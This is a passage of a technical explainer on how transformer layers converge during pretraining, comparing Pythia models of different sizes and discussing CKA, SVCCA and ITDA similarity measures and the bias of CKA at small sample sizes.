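# Layer convergence during transformer pretraining at different model sizes

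## What it means for a layer to converge

Layer convergence is the process by which each layer of a neural network approaches its final state during training. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a stack of layers that train at the same time, but some may converge before others. Researchers study convergence by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights from different steps of training.

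How quickly layers converge seems to depend on model size. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compared five models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers, or weights). In the largest model, nearly all layers resembled their final state within the first 20% of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, most layers remained different from their final state for most of training. Interpreting this result requires knowing what a layer produces, how resemblance is measured, and what else differs between the five models besides their size.

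### Pretraining and the parts of a transformer

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions. The loss at a single position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01.

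At each training step, the optimizer takes a batch of text, computes the gradient (how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight), and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The learning rate scales the shift. The loss is computed for the whole model, so no layer has its own target, and each layer's gradient depends on the current state of all the others.

An embedding table turns each token into a vector of D numbers, where D is the model's width. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between tokens. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) break an attention head's work into three operations. The head computes a value vector for every token from that token's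 residual stream. For each token, it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors of that token and earlier ones. Finally, it multiplies this average by an output matrix to get a vector of width D. The attention sublayer runs several heads in parallel and adds the sum of their outputs to the stream. The MLP is a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. One matrix expands the vector, typically to four times the width, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to width D.

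Diehl Martinez and colleagues write the two updates that layer l makes to the stream as

x′ = xₗ₋₁ + Attention(xₗ₋₁)

xₗ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here x₀ holds the embeddings of all the tokens in a text. After the last layer, the readout, or unembedding matrix, turns each token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

These equations simplify the Pythia models in two ways. They leave out layer normalization, a rescaling of the vector before each sublayer, and they put the sublayers in sequence, whereas Pythia runs them in parallel. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a description of an earlier model from the same code library, gives the parallel form:

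xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Attention(LN₁(xₗ₋₁)) + MLP(LN₂(xₗ₋₁))

where LN₁ and LN₂ are the two normalizations. In a Pythia layer, then, the MLP does not receive the output of the attention sublayer beside it, only the outputs of earlier layers.

In both forms, a sublayer's activations are the vectors it adds to the stream on a given text, either the Attention(…) term or the MLP(…) term. The stream itself is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, so two neighboring layers share most of it. Activations mostly separate out one sublayer's contribution, but not completely, since a sublayer computes its output from the stream that reaches it. The activations of layer 20 can change during training while its weights stay the same, because layers 1 to 19 have changed.

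### Four meanings of convergence

The literature on training uses "convergence" in at least four senses. The first, used in the Pythia result above, is settling, in which a layer's activations come to resemble those of the same layer at the last checkpoint of the same run. The second is that the weights stop moving. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) defines movement as the difference between the weights at one checkpoint and the next, so convergence in this sense means that the difference shrinks towards zero. The third is agreement across runs, which compares two models at the same training step that differ only in their random seed, the number the software uses to generate the initial weights and the order of the data. The fourth is the flattening of the loss, which practitioners usually watch.

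An invented model, small enough to check by hand, shows that these need not occur together. Its input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1. One hidden unit computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the prediction is v × h. In the training data the two numbers are always equal, and the correct prediction is their shared value. The squared error is then (v(w₁ + w₂) − 1)², so any weights for which v(w₁ + w₂) = 1 fit the training data perfectly. The table shows two runs, each a sequence of hand-picked weights. Its last column gives h on the test inputs (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1).

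| Run and checkpoint | w₁ | w₂ | v | Training loss | h on the four test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| A, middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| A, last | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2, 2, −2, −2 |
| B, early | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| B, middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, −1 |
| B, last | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

In run A the hidden unit has its final pattern from the start, but the loss still falls from 0.64 to 0 because v is wrong at first. Between the middle and last checkpoints the loss is flat and the pattern stays the same apart from its scale, but w₁ doubles and v halves. In run B the loss is flat throughout, while the hidden unit goes from following the first clue to following the second. Both runs end with a perfect fit, but their outputs are opposite whenever the clues differ.

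Real networks can also converge by one measure but not by another. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, presented early evidence that the weights can move a long way through flat regions while the loss appears to have converged. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, measured the gradient while training ResNet-101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. Within each period of constant learning rate, the loss leveled off while the size of the gradient stayed roughly constant. The effect persisted at lower learning rates and when one run was extended from 90 to 300 epochs (passes through the data). It was even stronger in Transformer-XL, a language model, but on the smaller CIFAR-10 image set the gradient could go to zero.

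Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a function of two parameters, 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂. Gradient descent on this function provably settles at one point if the learning rate is below 0.02. It settles quickly at 0.01, but at 0.04 it eventually jumps among a handful of points for the rest of the run. The average loss over time is then steady even though the parameters keep changing.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, is another reason they keep moving. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) analyzes AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, and derives an equilibrium in which a weight vector's length stays steady while its direction keeps changing. The expected rotation per step is √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and β₁ sets how far back the optimizer averages its gradients. For η = 0.001, λ = 0.1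 and β₁ = 0.9, this is about 0.003 radians, or a fifth of a degree, per step. The rotation slows as the learning rate falls and stops only if it reaches zero.

Runs with different seeds can grow less alike even as each one's loss falls. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found this between roughly steps 256 and 2,000 when they compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models. Later in training, a run can also approach its own endpoint without getting closer to the endpoints of other runs. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured agreement on answers to multiple-choice questions, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. From about step 10,000 onward, agreement between seeds stayed near 0.5, while each run's agreement with its own last checkpoint kept rising.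 They measured outputs rather than layers, but the same distinction applies to layers.

Training runs with the same seed can also end with different weights. *PolyPythias* includes a few extra runs of the 160-million-parameter model that were supposed to vary only the initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the originally released versions shared both their initial weights and their data order with the standard model. They should have been copies of it, but by the last step their weights were about as far from the standard model's as those of runs with a different data order.

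### Measuring resemblance with CKA

Judging whether a layer has converged requires a score for how similar two sets of activations are. Comparing them number by number would be too strict. Elhage and colleagues point out that the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, since one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it, without changing the model's behavior.

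Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, allows for this. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare layers, and Diehl Martinez and colleagues use its linear version. Let X be a table of one sublayer's activations at some checkpoint, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, and let Y be the table for the same sublayer and the same tokens at the last checkpoint. First subtract from every column its mean. Then

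CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator is the same as the dot product of two other tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries say how similar each token's vector is to every other token's. CKA therefore compares the arrangement of the tokens relative to one another, and the coordinates in which each checkpoint happens to express that arrangement drop out.

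A case with four tokens and a width of two can be worked by hand. Suppose that at an early checkpoint a sublayer produces the rows (3, 1), (−1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0). Both columns have a mean of 1, and subtracting it gives X. Let Y be the centered activations at the last checkpoint:

| Token | X (early checkpoint) | Y (last checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
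| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX are diagonal matrices with diagonal entries (8, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 2), respectively. The norm of XᵀX is √(64 + 4) ≈ 8.25, and the norm of YᵀY is √8 ≈ 2.83. The squared entries of YᵀX sum to 20, so the score is 20 / (8.25 × 2.83) ≈ 0.86.

Rotating X by a quarter turn changes its rows to (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The nonzero entries of YᵀX move off the diagonal and become 4 and −2, but their squares still sum to 20. The norm of XᵀX does not change either, so the score is still 0.86. Multiplying all of X by ten also leaves the score unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator both grow a hundredfold. But stretching X by different amounts in different directions can change the score. For example, halving only the first column of the original X turns it into Y and raises the score to 1.

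Kornblith and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. A score unaffected by any invertible linear map, including stretching, could not distinguish between any two sets of activations that have full rank and at least as many dimensions as examples. They also argue that such a score would discard meaningful information, since the directions in which activations vary most tend to be similar across networks trained from different starting points.

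In the toy model above, the formula gives run A a score of 1 against its last checkpoint at every stage, while run B scores 0, then 0.5, then 1. These scores depend on the test inputs. On the training data alone, where the two clues always agree, run B would also score 1 throughout, and the scores would not show its change from one clue to the other. Likewise, a CKA curve for a language model measures convergence only on the text used to compute it.

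CKA does not change under rotation, so a sublayer from early in training can score 1 against its final version and still not work in its place, because the rest of the final model may depend on output along different axes. The usual estimate of CKA also tends to be too high for layers that are wide relative to the number of tokens, which matters when comparing narrow and wide models.

### The Pythia suite

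Studying how layers converge requires checkpoints from the whole of training, and comparing model sizes requires models that were otherwise trained the same way. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* suite for this kind of research. It originally had eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and two more were added later, at 14 and 31 million. Every model trained on the same text in the same order for 143,000 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion. The public release includes 154 checkpoints for each model: the untrained network, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

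The suite has two copies, one trained on the Pile, a large collection of English documents, and the other on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. The deduplicated version has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times. Diehl Martinez and colleagues studied the deduplicated copy, while the runs with different seeds in *PolyPythias* use the standard Pile.

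Biderman and colleagues trained all the models on the same data in the same order. They also used the same batch size for every model, although small models are commonly trained with smaller batches. At step 20,000, for example, the smallest and largest models have therefore processed exactly the same text, so differences between their layers cannot come from the text they were trained on. Other settings vary, as the figures for the five models in the settling study show.

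| Model | Parameters outside the embedding and readout | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 512 | 0.001 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.0002 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 |

The learning rate in each run rises to its peak during a short warm-up, then declines along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. Settling is measured against the last checkpoint, where training stopped. The weights were probably still changing at that point because the learning rate had not decayed to zero.

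From the smallest of these models to the largest, width grows fivefold and depth more than fivefold, while the peak learning rate drops to less than a sixth. No two models in the table differ in only one respect. The 410M and 1.4B models come closest, since both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, but the larger one has twice the width and a learning rate one third lower. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the 70M model saw roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 2.8B model about 107. Larger models in the Pythia suite therefore differ in more than size, and their lower learning rates could by themselves change how soon a layer comes to resemble its final state.

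## Early layers settle before late layers

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared the layers of small image classifiers during training with their final versions and found that layers near the input generally reached their final form first. Researchers have since seen this bottom-up order in other networks, though they disagree about its cause. The order complicates comparisons of model sizes because larger models, including those in the Pythia suite, are usually deeper too, so an effect of a layer's position could be mistaken for an effect of size.

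### The SVCCA experiments

Like CKA, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) starts from two tables of activations for the same inputs. Raghu and colleagues treat each neuron, or column of the table, as a vector of its outputs over the whole dataset. They treat a layer as the subspace its neurons span, which is the set of all output patterns that weighted sums of those neurons can produce.

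The method has two steps. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which each layer's activations vary most, and keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. This removes directions that are mostly noise. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the weighted sum of directions in one layer and the weighted sum in the other that correlate most strongly. It goes on to the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the smaller set runs out. The score is the average of these correlations:

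ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

where m is the number of directions in the smaller set.

Some changes lower CKA but not SVCCA. In the earlier four-token example, CKA was 0.86 because the first column of X was twice as large as the first column of Y. SVCCA is 1 for the same example because the matching columns correlate perfectly, regardless of their size.

In other cases SVCCA is far stricter than CKA, because it counts every direction it keeps equally, while CKA gives more weight to directions with high variance. Suppose a layer's activations vary in five uncorrelated directions, one with a variance of 100 and four with a variance of 4, both at an early checkpoint and at the last one. The large direction is the same at both checkpoints, but the other four early directions have no correlation with any of the layer's final activations. CKA is then 100² / (100² + 4 × 4²) ≈ 0.99, and SVCCA is 1/5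 = 0.2. The layer has settled according to CKA, even though four of its five directions have yet to take their final form.

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 images, then compared every layer at each point in training with every layer at the end. In both networks, layers approached their final form from the bottom up, except for the very top layers. They saw a similar pattern in a stacked LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank, and proposed freezing early layers partway through training to save computation.

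The last layer is an exception to this pattern, possibly because the labels largely determine what it has to produce. Raghu and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with different initial weights and found that the first and last layers were similar between the two networks, while the middle layers differed more.

Early layers may settle first partly because a later layer's output also changes when the layers below it change. Suppose, as a simplification that real networks need not follow, that each layer's own remaining change would leave a correlation of 0.95 with its final output, and that these effects multiply up the stack. Layer 1 would then have a correlation of 0.95 and layer 10 a correlation of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, even though every layer had the same amount left to learn.

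*LCA Loss Change Allocation for Neural Network Training* tracks learning differently, by dividing each change in the loss among the parameters that moved. It found that learning was synchronized across layers, often peaking on the same iterations, and that some entire layers raised the loss overall. This is compatible with the SVCCA result, since a layer can keep lowering the loss through small adjustments after its activations are close to their final form. But it does rule out interpreting the bottom-up order to mean that one layer finishes learning before the next begins.

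### Rival explanations

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, found that shallower layers, those nearer the input, tend to converge faster than deeper ones. They call this Layer Convergence Bias. They argue that shallow layers end up in flatter local minima, where a small change in the weights has little effect on the loss. This makes their gradients more stable and predictive from step to step, which allows faster training.

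A network with two weights shows what this explanation requires. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) studies one with the loss (1 − w₁w₂)², where each weight represents a layer. The loss is zero at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. Raising w₁ by 0.1 from there increases the loss to 0.0025, but raising w₂ by the same amount increases it to 0.04, so the minimum is flatter for the first layer.

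If gradient descent with learning rate η trains one weight at a time while the other stays at its final value, each step multiplies the remaining error in w₁ by 1 − 0.5η and in w₂ by 1 − 8η.

| Learning rate | Factor for w₁ (flatter) | Factor for w₂ (sharper) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 0.24 | 0.88 | −0.92 |

At the lower learning rate, the flatter layer converges much more slowly than the other. At the higher rate, it converges slightly faster, because w₂ overshoots its target on every step and its gradient keeps changing sign. A flatter layer therefore converges faster than another only when the learning rate or batch noise keeps the other from settling. If Chen and colleagues are right, the gap between early and late layers should depend on the learning rate. This matters for Pythia because its peak learning rate falls as the models get larger.

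Chen and colleagues also found that shallow layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function, while deeper layers usually learn the high-frequency ones. A low-frequency component varies slowly as the input changes, like sin(x) in the function sin(x) + 0.2 sin(20x). Networks generally learn such components sooner, so this difference between layers would fit with shallow layers converging first.

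A theoretical result points the other way. *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis* (2021) considers what happens when only one layer trains and the rest stay fixed. The changes in the network's output then depend on the kernel

κ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

where f is the output and the gradients run over that layer's weights alone. The kernel expresses how much an update that changes the output for input x also changes it for x′. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output, and the error along each one shrinks at a rate that depends on its eigenvalue. The analysis predicts that training an initial layer favors high-frequency patterns more than training a later layer does. In ordinary training all the layers change together, so the prediction does not refute what Chen and colleagues observed. But it does make frequency a doubtful explanation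 for the bottom-up order.

Adilova and colleagues collect two further explanations from the literature. One is that the gradients reaching shallow layers vanish as the loss falls. The other is that shallow layers stay close to their initial weights while deeper layers move further away. They point out that some of the explanations contradict each other, since it is unclear whether a shallow layer stops changing because it has reached its best state or because the gradient no longer reaches it. A similarity curve would look the same in either case.

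Early layers may stop changing because they receive too little gradient or because they have already reached a good state. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could start from a late checkpoint and enlarge the updates to the early layers only. If the layers had stalled for lack of gradient, they should start changing again and the loss should fall. If they had already reached a good state, larger updates should bring little or no benefit.

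*Layer-Specific Adaptive Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2015) attributes slow learning in the initial layers to very small gradients and gives each layer its own learning rate. With plain gradient descent on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 68.8% to 70.1% after 5,000 iterations, but by 60,000 iterations accuracy was about 78.7% with or without it. With the AdaGrad optimizer, a gain of about one percentage point remained at the end of training. Small gradients may therefore have slowed learning without lowering final accuracy, at least under plain gradient descent. Because the method adjusts the learning rates of all layers at once, these results cannot show how much the early layers contributed.

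Vanishing gradients are also a weaker explanation for modern language models. AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a layer whose gradients are uniformly small can still take steps of normal size. Normalization layers also help. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* proves, for a model of training with normalization layers, that the effective learning rates of different layers become equal over time at any constant learning rate, even if the gradients explode at first. It also identifies a critical learning rate above which the disparities widen for a while. The theorem does not apply directly to Pythia, whose learning rate rises and then decays.

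Comparing early layers' final activations with those at step 0 would test whether these layers merely stay near their starting point. High similarity would mean the layer counted as settled before it had learned anything. Restoring its initial weights in the trained network would then show whether its small change during training mattered. Adilova and colleagues cite earlier work in which resetting a layer this way hurt performance for only some layers.

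Their own experiments bear on the flatness explanation. They took two trained networks, replaced a layer in one with the average of that layer's weights in both, and measured how much the loss rose. In ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, averaging any single layer caused no substantial rise. When they averaged several layers together, the middle layers caused the increase, not the shallowest or deepest. But with a low learning rate and different initial weights, averaging shallow layers did raise the loss. The same happened with some shallow layers of a small 12-layer GPT-like model. This is only indirect evidence about the minima Chen and colleagues describe, because averaging measures the loss only along a straight line between two networks. It suggests that the loss is not especially flat in shallow layers under every training recipe.

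### A stricter measure on Pythia

In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) checked whether early layers settle before late ones in the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They say the CKA study by Diehl Martinez and colleagues had already replicated this order in Pythia, but they use a quite different measure.

ITDA builds a dictionary from a layer's own activations, usually taken from the residual stream. For each new activation, the matching pursuit algorithm picks the dictionary entry that fits it best, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats on the remainder for a fixed number of rounds. If the squared error still exceeds a threshold, ITDA adds the activation to the dictionary. Each entry is labeled with the text and token it came from. Leask and colleagues use these labels to compare two layers, dividing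 the number of entries the dictionaries share by the number that appear in either. Two dictionaries of 10,000 entries with 9,000 in common would score 9,000 / 11,000 ≈ 0.82.

They built a dictionary for every layer except the last, at intervals of 10,000 training steps, and compared each with the dictionary from the final checkpoint. Only the first two layers reached a score of 1, both during the last third of training, which begins around step 95,000. In the last comparison before the final checkpoint, each layer scored lower than the one below it, so the bottom-up order also held under this measure.

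The late date is largely due to how ITDA treats small differences. ITDA uses matching pursuit to subtract the part of an activation that the dictionary can already reconstruct, and a threshold on what remains determines whether the activation is added. A slight shift, even in a small component, can therefore change the outcome. Each addition also affects how well the dictionary fits later activations, so one early difference can lead to others. CKA has no threshold and is barely affected by changes in directions with little variance. In the five-direction example, CKA was 0.99 for a layer in which most directions had yet to change.

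CKA and ITDA also respond differently to scale. If all of a layer's activations grow by 10%, CKA stays the same, but the squared errors in ITDA, as Leask and colleagues define them, would grow by 21%. More activations would then exceed the threshold, even with the tokens in the same arrangement. Rotation cannot explain the gap between the two measures, because it leaves both unchanged.

A score of 1 is demanding. Separately trained copies of the same GPT-2 model overlapped by only 0.56 to 0.59 when Leask and colleagues pooled the dictionaries from all layers. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium overlapped by 0.46 to 0.47. A Pythia layer could therefore be much closer to its final form than to the same layer in another run and still score well below 1.

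ITDA seems to detect real differences that CKA misses. Leask and colleagues took pairs of GPT-2 models trained from different starting points and matched each layer in one to the most similar layer in the other. In the small models, the best match was the layer at the same depth 88% of the time under ITDA, compared with 69% under CKA and 50% under SVCCA. In the medium models, the figures were 89%, 61% and 44%. CKA evidently often scores a layer at another depth higher than the true counterpart, so a layer with a high CKA score may still change a good deal.

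It is less clear whether that further change affects the model's output. Raghu and colleagues reduced a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier to 25 well-chosen directions and kept nearly the same accuracy. Much of what a strict measure counts as unsettled could therefore have little effect on the output.

The ITDA check is less useful for comparing model sizes because it stops at 410 million parameters, below the sizes at which Diehl Martinez and colleagues saw nearly all layers settle early. Both studies include the 160-million-parameter model, and by either measure most of its layers remained unsettled for most of training. Running the ITDA check on the 2.8-billion-parameter model would show whether its layers also settle early by a stricter standard, or whether CKA scores were high while smaller components of the activations were still changing.

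## Activations in five Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Diehl Martinez and colleagues followed every layer of five Pythia models through training, which makes their study the most direct test of whether layers settle earlier in larger models. The largest model's CKA scores differed clearly from those of the two smallest. Some of that difference may come from how CKA behaves at different widths and from the choice of the last checkpoint as the reference, rather than from the layers themselves.

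### Checkpoints and text

For each model, they took the checkpoints at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, at steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps up to 143,000. They ran every checkpoint on the same text and used CKA to compare each sublayer's activations with its activations at the last checkpoint. The five models have 98 layers in total, so this produces 196 curves, half for attention and half for MLPs.

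The first fifth of training ends at step 28,600. Checkpoints around that point are 10,000 steps apart, or 7% of training, so the curves can show whether a layer settles in the first fifth or the second half of training, but not small differences in timing.

The text was the last batch of the training set. The deduplicated data ran out after about 98,700 steps and training then started on it again, so each document in the batch had appeared once before, though not necessarily cut into the same sequences. All five models were trained with the same repetition, so it could contribute to a gap between them only if large and small models respond differently to repeated text.

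### Scores after a fifth of training

By 20% of training, the MLP activations of the 2.8B model had an average CKA of 0.8 with their final state, and its attention activations averaged 0.7. In the 70M and 160M models, the averages were around 0.5. When activations vary in only one direction, CKA is the square of the correlation, so a CKA of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.89, and 0.5 to 0.71. Real activations vary in many directions, so these correlations are only a rough guide to the scale.

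The gap between the larger and smaller models comes from the later layers. In all five models, the early layers approached their final state first. Many later layers in the larger models also approached theirs early in training, whereas those in the smaller models did so only towards the end.

Averages over layers can mislead when models differ in depth, because the same number of slow layers lowers the average more in a shallower model. But a fixed number of slow layers at the top does not fit these results. If the top three layers of every model scored 0.3 at this point and all the others scored 0.85, the average would be 0.58 for a model with 6 layers and 0.80 for one with 32. Those values are close to the MLP averages for the 70M and 2.8B models, even though no layer in this example settles earlier in the larger model. The 160M model, which has 12 layers, would average 0.71, but it averaged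 only about 0.5. Diehl Martinez and colleagues also plot the spread across layers for the 160M and 2.8B models, and most layers of the 160M model stayed far from their final state for most of training.

If anything, greater depth should make the larger model's later layers settle more slowly, since a layer's activations change whenever the layers below it change. In the earlier illustration, where each layer's own remaining change left a correlation of 0.95, multiplying the correlations gives 0.74 after 6 layers and 0.19 after 32. The residual stream weakens this effect in a real transformer, because each layer supplies only part of the next layer's input. The later layers of the 2.8B model settled early despite having far more layers below them.

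The curves of the larger models also rose more steadily. A dip means that a layer moved away from its final state before coming back. With one run per size, it is hard to tell whether the dips in the small models come from their size or from events in those particular runs. Researchers could check this for sizes up to 410 million parameters with the *PolyPythias* runs, which used other random seeds.

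### Two models with the same depth

The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, so if the larger model's layers settle earlier, extra depth cannot be the reason.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues plot curves for both models but give no separate scores for them in the text. They report that larger models settle earlier on average across all five. If the 1.4B model's curve rises earlier, its size is one possible cause, but so are its peak learning rate, which is a third lower, and ordinary CKA's tendency to give higher scores in some wider models. The suite's 1B model, which the study left out, is as wide as the 1.4B model but has only 16 layers, so it would allow a comparison of different depths at the same width.

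The 2.8B model is unusual within the Pythia family. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used CKA to compare the residual streams of fully trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The middle layers of the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models resembled one another but not those of the 2.8B model. The difference began very early in the network. The first three layers were highly similar to one another in the other three models, but only the first two were in the 2.8B model. Brown and colleagues suggest that the 2.8B model's small attention heads may be responsible. They have 80 dimensions, compared with 128 in the 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models and 256 in the 1B model.

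The settling score compares a model only with itself, so an unusual final state does not directly raise or lower it. But the contrast between 0.8 and 0.5 depends on this one model, the largest of the five. The 6.9B model would be a more typical large Pythia model.

### The score for unrelated activations

Two unrelated sets of activations should have a CKA near 0, but ordinary CKA gives that result only when there are many more tokens than dimensions. We can see why with two tables, X and Y, each with n rows (tokens) and p columns (dimensions) of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

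The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. This matrix has p² entries, each a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. Each sum averages zero but is rarely exactly zero, and its square averages n, so the numerator is about np².

The denominator is ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖. Its two factors are about equal, so it is close to ‖XᵀX‖². Each of the p diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, which is about n, and squaring it gives about n². The remaining entries, roughly p² of them, have squares that average n, as before. The denominator is therefore about pn² + np², and

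CKA ≈ np² / (pn² + np²) = p / (n + p)

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a more general formula from earlier work that allows the two tables to have different widths. For equal widths it reduces to p / (n + p + 1), which is practically the same. To test the effect, they also compared a table of random numbers with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to other random tables with between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose as the second table got wider, even though the two tables were unrelated.

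The same bias raises the score of partly similar activations. If their true CKA is s, similar reasoning gives an ordinary score of about s + (1 − s) × p / (n + p). The table shows the results of both formulas for the five Pythia models, assuming that each sublayer uses all its dimensions equally. One Pythia sequence has 2,048 tokens, and a full batch has 2,097,152.

| Model | Width | Unrelated activations, one sequence | True CKA of 0.5, one sequence | Unrelated activations, full batch |
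|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.0002 |
| 160M | 768 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.0004 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.0005 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.0010 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.0012 |

With a single sequence, two models whose layers were equally far from their final state could score 0.60 and 0.78 just because one is wider. If the published averages came from one sequence, working backwards from them gives true values for the 2.8B model of 0.55 for MLPs and 0.33 for attention, compared with 0.38 for the 70M model. The MLP gap would shrink from 0.3 to less than 0.2, and the attention gap would disappear. With the full batch, the bias is too small to matter.

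The assumption of equal use makes this a worst case. When a few directions carry most of the variance, p in the formula falls to an effective number of dimensions known as the participation ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, define it as

γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the different directions. If all p variances are equal, γ equals p. In the earlier example with one direction of variance 100 and four of variance 4, γ is only about 1.3. A sublayer of width 2,560 with a participation ratio of 100 would have a bias of about 0.05 on a single sequence, instead of 0.56.

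Tokens from the same document share a topic and often repeat words, so n tokens hold less information than n independent samples would, which increases the bias. This hardly matters for a full batch, because even with all 2,560 dimensions used equally, the bias exceeds 0.05 only if the effective number of samples drops below about 49,000.

### How many tokens the study used

Diehl Martinez and colleagues write that they evaluated each checkpoint on the last batch. They don't report how many of its tokens they used to compute each score, so the size of the bias is unknown.

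They probably did not keep activations for the whole batch, because the files would be too large. The 2.8B model has 64 sublayers, each producing 2,560 numbers per token. At four bytes per number, a full batch would take about 1.4 terabytes for a single checkpoint. The first author's data release, *pythia-training-metrics* on Hugging Face, is 3.37 terabytes. If it holds the activations of all five models at every checkpoint, also at four bytes per number, those activations can come from at most about 90,000 tokens. With that many tokens, the bias at width 2,560 would be no more than about 0.03, but the release could also hold activations from far fewer tokens alongside other data.

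Another of their results rules out the worst case for at least some layers. To relate settling to the rank of the weight matrices, they sorted each model's layers by whether CKA had reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training. They report nonzero correlations for both attention and MLP sublayers in the 2.8B model. A correlation requires layers on both sides of the threshold, so at least one sublayer of each kind must have scored below 0.45. With 2,048 tokens and equally used dimensions, even unrelated activations would have scored 0.56. For those sublayers, either the sample was larger or the variance was less evenly spread, and the same is probably true of many others.

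### Removing the bias

The bias comes from comparing each token with itself. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of similarities between tokens, are each token's similarity to itself. These are never negative, so they add to the numerator of CKA even if X and Y have nothing in common. In the earlier example with four tokens, the diagonals contribute 10 of the 20 in the numerator. Their share shrinks as tokens are added, because a table for n tokens has n diagonal entries and n² − n others.

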